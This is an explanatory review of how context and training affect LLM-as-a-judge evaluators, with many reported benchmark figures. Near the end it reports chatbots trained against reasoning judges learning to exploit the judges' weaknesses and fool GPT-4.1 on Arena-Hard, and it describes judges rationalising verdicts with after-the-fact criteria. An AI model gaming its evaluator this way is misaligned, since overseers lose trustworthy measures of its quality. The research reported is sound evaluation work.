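A judge's training can partly make up for a missing source. It may supply the rough cost of a second floor, but it can't supply the contents of those three passages.

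### Four kinds of context

"Context" covers several kinds of material, which help with different problems. The table shows what each might be for the landlord's notice.

| Context | Example | What the judge can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | The landlord's request | Whether the hours and phone number are right |
| Reference answer | A notice that the landlord has already approved | Whether the new notice gives the same information |
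| User's circumstances | Many of the tenants read little English | Whether the wording suits its readers |
| Graded examples | Three earlier notices with their marks | How strict to be |

Graded examples show the judge what standard other people applied, so they serve much the same purpose as a rubric. They add no facts about the case being judged. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, they made GPT-4 more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

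### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured what source material contributes by running the same judge model on the same outputs with and without it, keeping the settings and the rest of the prompt the same. They used seven public datasets, which include summaries, answers to questions, translations and responses to instructions.

The clearest result comes from 1,100 claims in LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Showing three judges the document raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587, close to chance, to 0.775–0.795. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest judge, scored 0.795 with the document, although Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive, costs 10 to 17 times as much. The share of supported claims wrongly flagged as unsupported fell from 43% to 15%.

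A near-chance score is unsurprising when a judge must decide whether a document it hasn't seen supports a claim. The more useful finding is that the strongest judge's general knowledge hardly helped. Kumar and colleagues measured performance on RAGTruth with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged text that was really wrong. Without the passages, Opus scored 0.217, below Gemini's 0.336 with them. With the passages, Opus scored 0.476. On that task, a better judge was worth paying for mostly when it had the passages to check against.

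Showing the judge the source article can help by reducing false alarms, even when it doesn't expose more errors. On FRANK, a set of news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones, apparently because it was told to look for errors and had no way to check for them. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and only 31% of the correct ones, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769.

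In some tests, the source made little difference. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and both gains could be noise. On translations from English, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian when it also had the English text. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the English drew the judge's attention to meaning and away from other faults. They had classified 49 types of error by where the evidence for each lay. Adding the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the output and lowered it by 10 when the evidence was entirely within it. The case for adding the source is therefore much stronger when the judge is checking factual support than when it is checking grammar or style.

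Some of the other results depend on how the researchers matched a judge's complaints to the errors people had marked. On 400 RAGTruth answers, a small language model decided whether each complaint described a marked error, and the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. A second method counted an error as found if the text quoted in a complaint overlapped it, which gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. The judge without the source quoted so much text that it almost always overlapped the marked errors. The second method is clearly too lenient when a judge quotes that much, but no person checked the first method's decisions. The LLM-AggreFact results and the F1 scores don't depend on this matching because they use the datasets' own labels or scoring rules.

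Kumar and colleagues also wrote down their predictions in advance, as 83 clauses, and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the threshold they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. They drew the predictions from a theory by W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, who argued that a controller that senses only errors, not their causes, can never be perfect. Most of the numerical predictions based on this theory failed. The large differences between judges with and without the source hold up across datasets and models, but many of the finer results below come from a single run with one judge.

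### How much of the source a judge needs

Long documents make prompts expensive. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge still found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough for the test to miss its threshold. When the judge received everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

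A simpler change is to number the source sentences and require the judge to cite one for each complaint. This lowered false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and recall by half a percentage point. Having the judge restate the source before deciding lowered accuracy on summaries of long documents from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful.

The relevance of the added context matters more than its amount. When the researchers mixed the right source with ten irrelevant documents, the judge found 87% of the errors, down from 92%. Replacing the source with one from a different question was much more harmful. False alarms rose to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. These counts are high because the researchers pooled every complaint from three runs. The share of marked errors found also rose, from 61% with no source to 76%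 with the wrong one, but a judge that flags more text will find more errors by chance. A team whose search step often retrieves the wrong passages could therefore make its judge worse by passing them on.

Kumar and colleagues then compared the effects of context and criteria directly. On the same 166 answers, they ran all 16 combinations of four choices:

- whether the judge saw the user's question
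- whether it saw the source
- whether the prompt listed the types of requirement to check
- whether the judge was a language model or a small program that tests if one statement follows from another

Each choice's credit is its Shapley value, the average change it made across every order in which the choices could be added. For the language model, adding the source accounted for the entire gain in errors found, 32 percentage points. Adding the list of requirements reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. Adding the question neither increased the errors found nor reduced false alarms.

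This fits the idea that checklists and context fix different problems, but the evidence is thin. The researchers had predicted that the source would matter most of the four choices, but the choice of judge mattered more. This was because the small program called every statement unsupported when it had no source, and so "found" every error. They got the neater result by leaving that program out afterwards. What checklists and context each fix also varies between tasks. On the news summaries, the source only reduced false alarms, and in a test on instructions, a list of 25 requirement types raised the false-alarm rate by 19 points.

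### When a system acts on the judge's advice

In many products, a model revises its answer in response to a judge's complaints, so a mistaken complaint can damage correct work. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses, received a report on each and revised each response once. The program then counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the responses met.

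| What the model received before revising | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Before any revision) | 84% |
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no report | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| The checking program's list of actual failures | 90% |

Advice from the judge that could not see the task was worse than no advice. The model fixed about as many failures with that advice (90) as without it (98), but it broke 331 requirements it had already met, compared with 56 without the advice. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the other 146 were side effects of other edits. In a three-round version with 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

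Many developers would show a judge the user's message without the standing instructions that the chatbot also has to follow, though few would hide the whole task. Kumar and colleagues simulated this by removing every requirement about format, length and keywords from the request the judge saw. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. Without a report, it rose by 6 points on the same responses.

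The results on the other two datasets are less clear. On factual questions, a judge that saw the question but not the background text lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points, while telling the model to revise without a judge lowered it by 3.0. On arithmetic, the same instruction was by far the most harmful option, lowering accuracy by 19 points. IFEval is therefore the only dataset where a judge without the source did clearly worse than no judge.

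Giving the judge the missing material did not guarantee an improvement, because its complaints also have to be correct. Reports from Gemini with full context were barely more useful than simply telling the model to revise when tested on IFEval, and they made answers to arithmetic problems slightly worse. Reports from Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same material, improved results on all three datasets by 6 to 16 points.

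### When a reference answer helps

Many test sets include a correct answer to each question, and an evaluator can give the judge that answer along with the source or instead of it. Whether this helps depends on how many different answers would be acceptable.

FRANK includes a human-written reference summary for each article. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge this summary beside the article, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, and the judge wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. With the reference alone, it scored 0.552, no better than when it saw neither text. Two good summaries of an article can select different facts, and the judge apparently treated any fact missing from the reference as an error, even when the article in the same prompt supported it.

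Showing the judge a reference answer helped on questions with one right answer. The judge scored 0.919 with the reference answer alone, 0.852 with the background text alone and 0.645 with neither. Adding the reference to the background text raised the score by 0.051. Some of this advantage arises because correct answers usually repeat the reference, which makes them easy to pass. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it rose only from 85% with the background text to 88% with the reference. Each result held in three runs but comes from one dataset and one judge.

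The landlord's notice falls between these cases. An approved notice would show a judge the correct hours and phone number, but it might also lead the judge to object to a harmless extra sentence. The checklist avoided this problem by listing the facts that must appear.

Language-model judges have been given reference answers from the start. MT-Bench's standard procedure, called reference-guided grading, shows the judge a reference solution for mathematics and reasoning questions. GPT-4, which was also the judge, wrote those solutions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked all 40 and found errors in 15, so GPT-4 was grading some answers against its own mistakes. Some of the faulty solutions had the wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

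To test when a reference answer helps a judge, Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with full worked answers. Six models answered these questions and the 40 from MT-Bench, whose references the researchers had corrected. People then marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, and five of the models judged them too. The next table gives kappa with the human verdicts for three of these judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

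| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Judge's own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, the judges were of little use on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A correct reference closed most of the gap between these questions and the ones they could answer. With a correct reference, the small Qwen model agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did without a reference, or better. Using the judge's own answer as the reference worked poorly, and in pairwise comparison it lowered GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.16 on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong.

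The human graders saw the same expert answers as the judges, which may have inflated these results. Krumdick and colleagues partly addressed this objection with a further test, in which they took the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and used its answers as references. Pooled across all five judges, kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, 0.69 with the experts' answers and 0.46 with no reference. A correct answer therefore provides much of the benefit even when a model wrote it, and having an expert check a model's answer may be enough. That would take less time than writing one from scratch, since each expert question and answer took about an hour to write and check.

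References with a deliberate error led judges to mark correct answers as faulty and were worse than no reference, with a kappa of 0.21. References taken from a different question also did worse than no reference, both on questions the judge could answer and on those it couldn't. Their overall kappa of 0.50 made them seem harmless, but that figure may be misleading.

### Judges that overrule the reference

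Even a judge with a reference answer may not use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to questions from four datasets with wrong ones. They then asked 13 judges to grade two answers to each question, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judges were supposed to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference they had been given, whatever they believed.

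Some replacements came at random from other questions with the same type of answer, so the reference for a question about a goalkeeper might name someone who had never played football. Others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five judges lost on SciQ, a set of science questions. With the original references, they scored between 92% and 99%.

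| Judge | Loss with a random replacement | Loss with a plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

A judge that ignored the replacement and relied only on its own knowledge would misjudge both answers to each question and score zero. Llama's accuracy was 36% with random replacements, so it relied on its own knowledge more often than on the reference. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that plainly matched the reference. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every dataset, so this fault may be becoming less common in newer models.

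The judges' own beliefs appear to cause the loss. When Lee and colleagues instead changed the reference to match what the judge believed, the loss almost disappeared. The loss was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly.

Better prompts helped GPT-4o only a little. With random replacements, a firmer instruction to follow the reference cut its loss on SciQ from 49 points to 34, but adding examples of correct grading left the loss at 49. With plausible replacements, the examples slightly increased the loss on all four datasets.

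It is debatable whether overruling a wrong reference is a fault. A judge that does so breaks its instructions but is factually right, and Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges grade an answer correctly after detecting that the reference was wrong. Overruling the reference does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. A judge's knowledge is most likely to be out of date on fast-changing facts, so it is reassuring that judges followed the reference more often on those.

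Faulty references misled judges in one study, but judges ignored them in the other, probably because the questions differed. Few models strongly favor one answer on how to account for a particular lease, but most do on school science questions. If this explains the difference, judges will tend to follow references on topics where they have little knowledge, which is also where they are least able to detect a wrong reference.

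### The user's circumstances

For some questions, a judge can't tell whether an answer is good without knowing who asked. A cheerful reply to "Is coffee good for you?" may be fine for most people but poor advice for someone with high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 3,580 requests from five common test sets and classed 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information. A request could fall into more than one class.

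Language models filled the gaps by inventing follow-up questions and answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." They wrote about nine for each of 1,881 requests. In a check of 154 requests, people rated about three-quarters of the questions as important.

Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of chatbots under three conditions, with the added details shown to nobody, to the raters only, or to both the raters and the chatbots. Agreement among five judge models was 3 to 11 percentage points higher with the details than without. Agreement among human raters also rose, by 3 to 9 points, though only one of those gains was statistically significant. The human raters also had to check whether each reply respected each detail before giving a verdict, and this checklist-like step may explain some of their gain.

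The reported win rates give some indication of whether the details brought the judges' verdicts closer to people's, which agreement within each group doesn't show. The table shows the first chatbot's share of wins minus the second's, in percentage points.

| Chatbots compared | Raters | No details | Raters see details | Raters and chatbots see details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −9 | −10 | +20 |
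| | Judges | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| | Judges | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| | Judges | +16 | −6 | +28 |

When the raters saw the details about the user but the chatbots did not, the judges came to favour a different chatbot than people did in two of the three pairs. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the details reversed the judges' preference but barely changed people's. In the third pair, the details led the judges to favour the same chatbot as people. The human figures come from only 100 comparisons per condition, so a lead of 10 points could be chance. Still, these results give no evidence that telling judges about the user reliably brings them closer to human raters when the replies were written without those details.

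Once the chatbots had the details too, people and judges preferred the same chatbot in all three pairs, though the judges did so by wider margins and almost never declared a tie. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that judges check the details one by one and pick a winner based on small differences, while people are willing to call two good replies equal.

Without information about the user, a judge still has to rate a reply by how well it would suit some kind of user. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary replies suited different people. Its ratings were highest for users who were Western, well-off, and young or middle-aged. Human ratings of the same replies correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age but only 0.28 for income, so the income finding is weak.

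### Explaining what the judge doesn't know

Context can also explain words that are unfamiliar to a judge. Safety judges, which screen requests for harmful content, need this because slang changes quickly and some of it exists to evade filters. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on 194 English requests containing terms or events from after July 2024, the training cutoff for many of the judges. They added a short explanation of the unfamiliar term to each request.

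The explanations raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, gained the most, at 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Some smaller judges caught up with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an up-to-date glossary may be a cheap alternative to a newer model. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms and events did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges already knew them. In support of this, the judges changed their verdicts less often when a request's words were common in large collections of web text.

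Explanations written for a different request did little harm, unlike the wrong documents in the RAGTruth test. The difference may come from the tasks. A judge can ignore a definition of a word that doesn't appear in the request, but a judge that has to check an answer against an unrelated document will find many apparent discrepancies.

The judges had more trouble with a new policy than with new facts. Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe" in the prompt, for example by making any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. On the multilingual requests, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Most judges did apply an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe, so the instructions were not too hard to follow. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 but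 kept the rest of the definition, the judges adapted more than twice as well.

Leaving out the safety definition made almost no difference to accuracy under the standard policy. If the written policy matches what the judge learned in training, testers can't tell from high agreement with people whether the judge is following the policy. Developers may want safety judges to resist attempts to change their standards, so some of this rigidity could be deliberate.

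### Whether judges use the context they have

A judge given the right material may still use it poorly. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, which tests how well judges use context with 2,000 pairs of responses to questions or requests for summaries. For each pair, the judge has the source and must pick the better response. In one example, both responses correctly name the team with the first pick in the 2015 basketball draft, but one adds a claim about 2018 that the source doesn't support.

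The benchmark ranks responses in a fixed order of priority:

1. A response should decline to answer if, and only if, the source lacks the information.
2. If both responses give an answer, the more faithful one wins.
3. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one wins.
4. If they are equally complete, the more concise one wins.

OpenAI's o1, the best of 20 models, chose correctly in 55.3% of cases, and the best model trained specifically as a judge reached 51.4%. On this measure, which Xu and colleagues call "consistent accuracy", a model apparently has to choose correctly in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%, not 50%. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better.

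Since every judge in this test had the source, the benchmark can't show how much the source helped. It does show that checking a response against a source is only part of the task. A response can be more complete but less faithful than its rival, and the source doesn't determine which matters more. The prompt's author has to decide that, just as a checklist's author has to choose a combining rule.

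## The case for training judges to reason before they decide

Some judges do badly even when given the right material, as those tested in ContextualJudgeBench did, and many can't grade answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. Supporters of trained judges want to remove these weaknesses rather than work around them with checklists and context. They argue that a prompt can only direct skills the judge already has, so developers should train the judge itself to work through an evaluation.

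Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, also object to writing criteria by hand. An essay and a maths problem need different kinds of checking, and they argue that nobody can write suitable instructions for every task a judge may meet. A judge with the right training would work out for itself what to check.

### The training recipe

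The obvious way to teach this would be to show the model good evaluations written by people, but few exist. Researchers therefore train on verdicts, which are easier to check:

1. Collect pairs of outputs in which one is known to be better.
2. Have the judge write many evaluations of each pair, each ending in a verdict.
3. Compare each verdict with the known answer. Nobody grades the reasoning.
4. Update the model so that reasoning like that in the successful evaluations becomes more likely.

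For maths, the pairs are easy to get. A model writes several solutions, and a program checks which ones reach the right answer. For open requests, researchers have a model alter the request slightly and answer the altered version. That answer becomes the worse one in the pair for the original request. In the landlord's case, the altered request might ask for a notice about the heating. The result would be a good notice about the wrong subject, because the landlord is about to turn off the water.

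The main versions of the recipe differ in step 4. Preference training collects the evaluations first, then teaches the model to favour good ones over bad ones. Reinforcement learning gives the model a numerical reward for each evaluation as it is produced during training. *Think-J* (Huang, He and Zhou, 2026) tried both methods and reports that its approach improved judges without extra human labels. *JURIST* (2026), which trains small judges of computer code, also allows either method.

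### Preference training in EvalPlanner

EvalPlanner, the method of Saha and colleagues, splits an evaluation into a plan, its execution and a verdict. In one of their examples, a user asks for only two attributes of a pub called The Phoenix, its name and type. The judge plans to check that both attributes are there and match the text, and that nothing has been added. It then follows the plan, finds that one response also gives the location and price range, and picks the other.

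For the first round of training data, the model wrote its plans from the request alone, so it couldn't choose criteria to suit a favourite. The trained judge receives the request and both responses together, so it no longer has that safeguard. For each training pair, the model writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times in each order of the responses, which gives 40 evaluations. The model first learns to imitate evaluations that reached the right verdict. It then goes through two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares a good evaluation with a bad one and widens this gap:

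gap = log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))

P is the probability that the model now gives to an evaluation, and P₀ is the probability it gave before the round began.

Saha and colleagues say that this improves both plans and their execution. But in their formula for building the data, the good and bad evaluations in a pair share the same plan. The plan's probability therefore cancels out when DPO compares the two, so DPO can't directly favour a good plan over a bad one. Plans would improve only through the imitation step or as a side effect.

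The training data contained about 22,000 pairs, of which 17,588 were based on real chatbot requests and 4,141 on maths problems. On RewardBench, a standard set of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 84.0% to 93.9%. In a smaller experiment with only 2,500 maths problems, training the model to give verdicts without reasoning raised its score from 84.0% to 86.2%. Training it to imitate good evaluations raised the score to 86.8%, and adding DPO raised it to 90.5%. Learning from mistakes through DPO therefore seems to matter more than simply writing out the reasoning. However, the verdict-only version apparently had no DPO, so it is unclear how much DPO would have improved it.

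### The reward in J1

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used nearly the same data but trained with reinforcement learning. Their basic reward depends only on the verdict:

reward = 1 if the verdict names the better response, 0 otherwise

They also tested a stricter reward that counters order bias. The judge sees each pair in both orders and earns 1 only if it is right both times:

both-orders reward = (reward in one order) × (reward in the other)

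The table works through the four possible outcomes for one pair.

| Verdict when the better response comes first | Verdict when it comes second | Basic rewards | Both-orders reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| First | First | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Second | First | 0 and 0 | 0 |

A judge that always chose the first response would average 0.5 on the basic reward, the same as random guessing. On the both-orders reward it would get 0, while random guessing would average 0.25. The judge in the last row is consistent but also gets 0, because it picked the worse response both times.

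The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the judge write five evaluations from the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If three of the five are right, the average is 0.6. Training then makes the right evaluations, which are 0.4 above the average, more likely and the wrong ones, which are 0.6 below it, less likely. If all five are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

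With Llama 3.1 8B, the stricter reward did reduce order bias. On pairs with checkable answers, the untrained model changed its verdict in 44% of cases when the order changed. Training on both orders with the basic reward lowered this to 37%, and the stricter reward lowered it to 29%. The share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 30% to 39% with the basic reward and 44% with the stricter one. Accuracy in a single order was slightly lower with the stricter reward, at 58.4% compared with 59.2%. Whitehouse and colleagues' main results for this model match those from the basic reward, so they don't include the extra gain in consistency.

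Direct scoring addresses order bias more thoroughly. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge to score each response by itself from 0 to 10, and rewarded it when the better response of a pair got the higher score, so no one had to supply scores for training. Their best 32B judge, trained for both direct scoring and pairwise comparison, ranked 70.6% of pairs correctly by direct scoring. In pairwise comparison, it was right in both orders for 67.0% of the same pairs. A weakness of direct scoring is that it produced ties in 10.5% of the pairs.

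### Scores before and after training

The table compares judges on three benchmarks and on their average across the five benchmarks that Whitehouse and colleagues used. FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs in which only one response meets every stated requirement. JudgeBench has 350 hard pairs in which only one response is correct. On both, a verdict counts only if the judge is right with the two responses shown in either order, so random guessing would score about 25%.

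| Judge | Training as a judge | RewardBench | FollowBenchEval | JudgeBench | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 69.5 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | J1 | 85.7 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 48.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | EvalPlanner | 93.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | J1 | 93.3 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 90.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 77.3 |
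| Qwen3 32B | J1 | 93.6 | 77.1 | 71.4 | 80.8 |
| OpenAI o3 | None | 86.4 | 66.8 | 75.7 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 90.6 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 78.4 |

The gains for the Llama models are large, and the 70B rows suggest that reinforcement learning is a little better than preference training on similar data. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of the 8B model on the same pairs to output only a number. The reasoning judge did better on four of the five benchmarks.

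The gain for Qwen3 32B was much smaller, an average of 3.5 points and only 0.6 on JudgeBench. Unlike the Llama models, Qwen3 had already learned to reason at length before anyone trained it as a judge. This supports the argument that judges need reasoning skill, but it weakens the case for teaching that skill through judging, because general training in reasoning may supply most of it.

### Judges that write their own criteria

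EvalPlanner's plans resemble the task-specific checklists that TICK and RocketEval produce, but the judge writes the plans itself. Saha and colleagues let the judge choose what form the plans take. In an early test, free-form plans did slightly better than lists of criteria or verification questions.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose judge that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on this idea. For each request, the judge writes a set of principles, critiques the responses against them and scores each response from 1 to 10. During training, it earns +1 if it scores the best response above all the others and −1 otherwise. If the first of two responses is better, scores of 7 and 4 earn +1, and scores of 7 and 7 earn −1. The same rule works for more than two responses. When there is only one, its score must match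 the known label.

Liu and colleagues first tested whether writing principles helps an untrained judge. On hard chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. It scored 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. The filter used the known answers, apparently for the test cases themselves, so it would tend to raise the scores even if the principles were no better. GPT-4o's lack of improvement with its own unfiltered principles is more informative, because it suggests that simply asking a judge for criteria isn't enough.

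The trained judge, based on Gemma 2 27B, averaged 69.9% over four benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version trained without principles and 71.3% for GPT-4o. Sampling 32 evaluations and adding up their scores raised the trained judge's average to 71.0%, and using a second model to discard weak evaluations raised it to 72.8%. Each evaluation starts from newly written principles, so sampling 32 of them is rather like averaging over 32 checklists, though it takes 32 times as much compute as a single evaluation.

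J1 used far less training data than DeepSeek's judge, which Whitehouse and colleagues say learned from 1.27 million examples by imitation and 237,000 by reinforcement learning. J1's best judge still scored higher on pairs with checkable answers, 76.8% to 59.8%. That comparison overstates the benefit of J1's training, because Qwen3 32B already scored 66.5% on those pairs before any of it.

Whitehouse and colleagues also report that J1 learned to set out criteria and write its own reference answers. The training prompt asks for both, so these behaviors didn't have to emerge from training alone, though training may have made them more useful.

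### Trained judges and general-purpose models in 2026

J1's 32B judge had a higher average than o3, but o3 did better on JudgeBench, the hardest test of factual and logical correctness in the table. Later work has mostly tried to get similar results from smaller models. *J4R* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to resist order effects and reports that it outperformed GPT-4o by 6.7%. *JudgePanel* (2026) trained a compact judge to carry out alone the kind of discussion that would otherwise require several large models. Some developers instead build "agentic" judges, which work in several steps and can use tools such as a program that runs code. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), strong reasoning judges without such tools matched or slightly surpassed the best agentic judge on JudgeBench.

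*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent detailed comparison. Its 8B judge scored 87.2% on RewardBench and 75.7% on RM-Bench, a test of whether style misleads a judge. GPT-4o scored 86.7% and 72.5%. A small trained judge can therefore match a much larger general-purpose model, but GPT-4o was more than two years old by then, and the comparison included no general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026. The evidence supports training as a way to make small judges good, but it doesn't show that a trained judge is better than the strongest current models, most of which have already had extensive training in reasoning.

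### Do the training pairs teach what people prefer?

The recipe needs pairs with a known answer, and these are easiest to find where a program can check the answer. A judge trained on such pairs may not get better at assessing advice, tone or style.

Supporters can reply that most of the pairs in EvalPlanner and J1 came from real chatbot requests. But in the altered-request method, the worse response answers a slightly different question, and a judge could learn to spot that mismatch without learning to tell a dull answer from an engaging one.

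J1's results offer a test because one of its benchmarks, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two halves, one with checkable answers and the other with people's votes on chatbot replies. Whitehouse and colleagues report accuracy on the checkable half and the average of both halves. The figures below for human votes are calculated from those numbers and may be off by a few tenths of a point.

| Judge | Checkable answers, before and after J1 | Human votes, before and after J1 |
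|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7 → 59.2 | 56.5 → 60.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7 → 72.9 | 65.9 → 66.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.5 → 76.8 | 66.5 → 66.8 |

For the two larger models, training raised accuracy by 7 and 10 points on answers a program could check, but by less than one point on human votes. This is the most serious evidence against using the recipe to bring judges' decisions closer to people's. But the larger models may already have been near the highest score the votes allow, because people often disagree about chatbot replies. None of the judges that Liu and colleagues tested on the same votes scored above 68.3%, and GPT-4o scored 67.1%.

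Newer work still mostly uses tasks with checkable answers. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains and tests its judges on mathematics, code and safety.

### Does the reasoning produce the verdict?

The standard reward for training a judge depends only on whether its verdict is right. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this reward gives equal credit to every word of an evaluation, including the parts where the judge chooses its criteria. A judge could pick the longer response because it is longer, write criteria that justify the choice, and still be rewarded if the verdict is right.

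Chen and colleagues tested whether training encourages this. Their judge writes criteria for each pair, decides which response is better on each one, and then picks an overall winner. They compared its output with people's written comments on the same responses, which another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, had turned into criteria and verdicts.

| Training | Overall winner correct | Criteria match people's | Correct on matching criteria |
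|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Added reward for the overall winner | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Added rewards for the steps as well | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Rewarding the judge only for picking the right overall winner improved its verdicts but made its reasoning worse. A language model did the matching, so the exact percentages may be imprecise, but the same model scored all three versions.

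The remedy was to check each criterion separately. During training, a small second model saw the request, both responses and one criterion, but not the judge's verdict. The judge's extra reward was the share of criteria on which the two models agreed:

criterion reward = criteria on which they agree / all criteria

Suppose a judge prefers response A and rates it the winner on all four of its criteria. If the second model scores A as the winner on two, B as the winner on one and the fourth as a tie, the reward is 2/4 = 0.5. This removes the incentive to favour A on every criterion. The judge also learned from model-written rubrics during training but did not see them afterwards.

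This improved the reasoning much more than the verdicts. For the 4B judge, average accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench rose only from 78.3% to 79.7%. Verdicts and written reasoning can evidently improve separately, so a good verdict is weak evidence that its explanation is sound. That may not matter to someone who only wants to rank chatbots, but someone who wants to fix a response needs the explanation to be right. A checklist with a fixed combining rule helps here because the rule calculates the verdict from the checklist answers, though individual answers can still be wrong.

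Some evidence suggests that training on another judge's reasoning also helps. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used judges to train chatbots, then had a stronger "gold-standard" judge grade the results. Chatbots trained with non-reasoning judges didn't get high grades. Those trained with reasoning judges did, but only if the judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning and not just its verdicts. However, the chatbots earned those grades by learning to write text that exploited the judges' weaknesses. The same tricks also worked on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark, where they fooled GPT-4.1.

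### New tasks and new criteria

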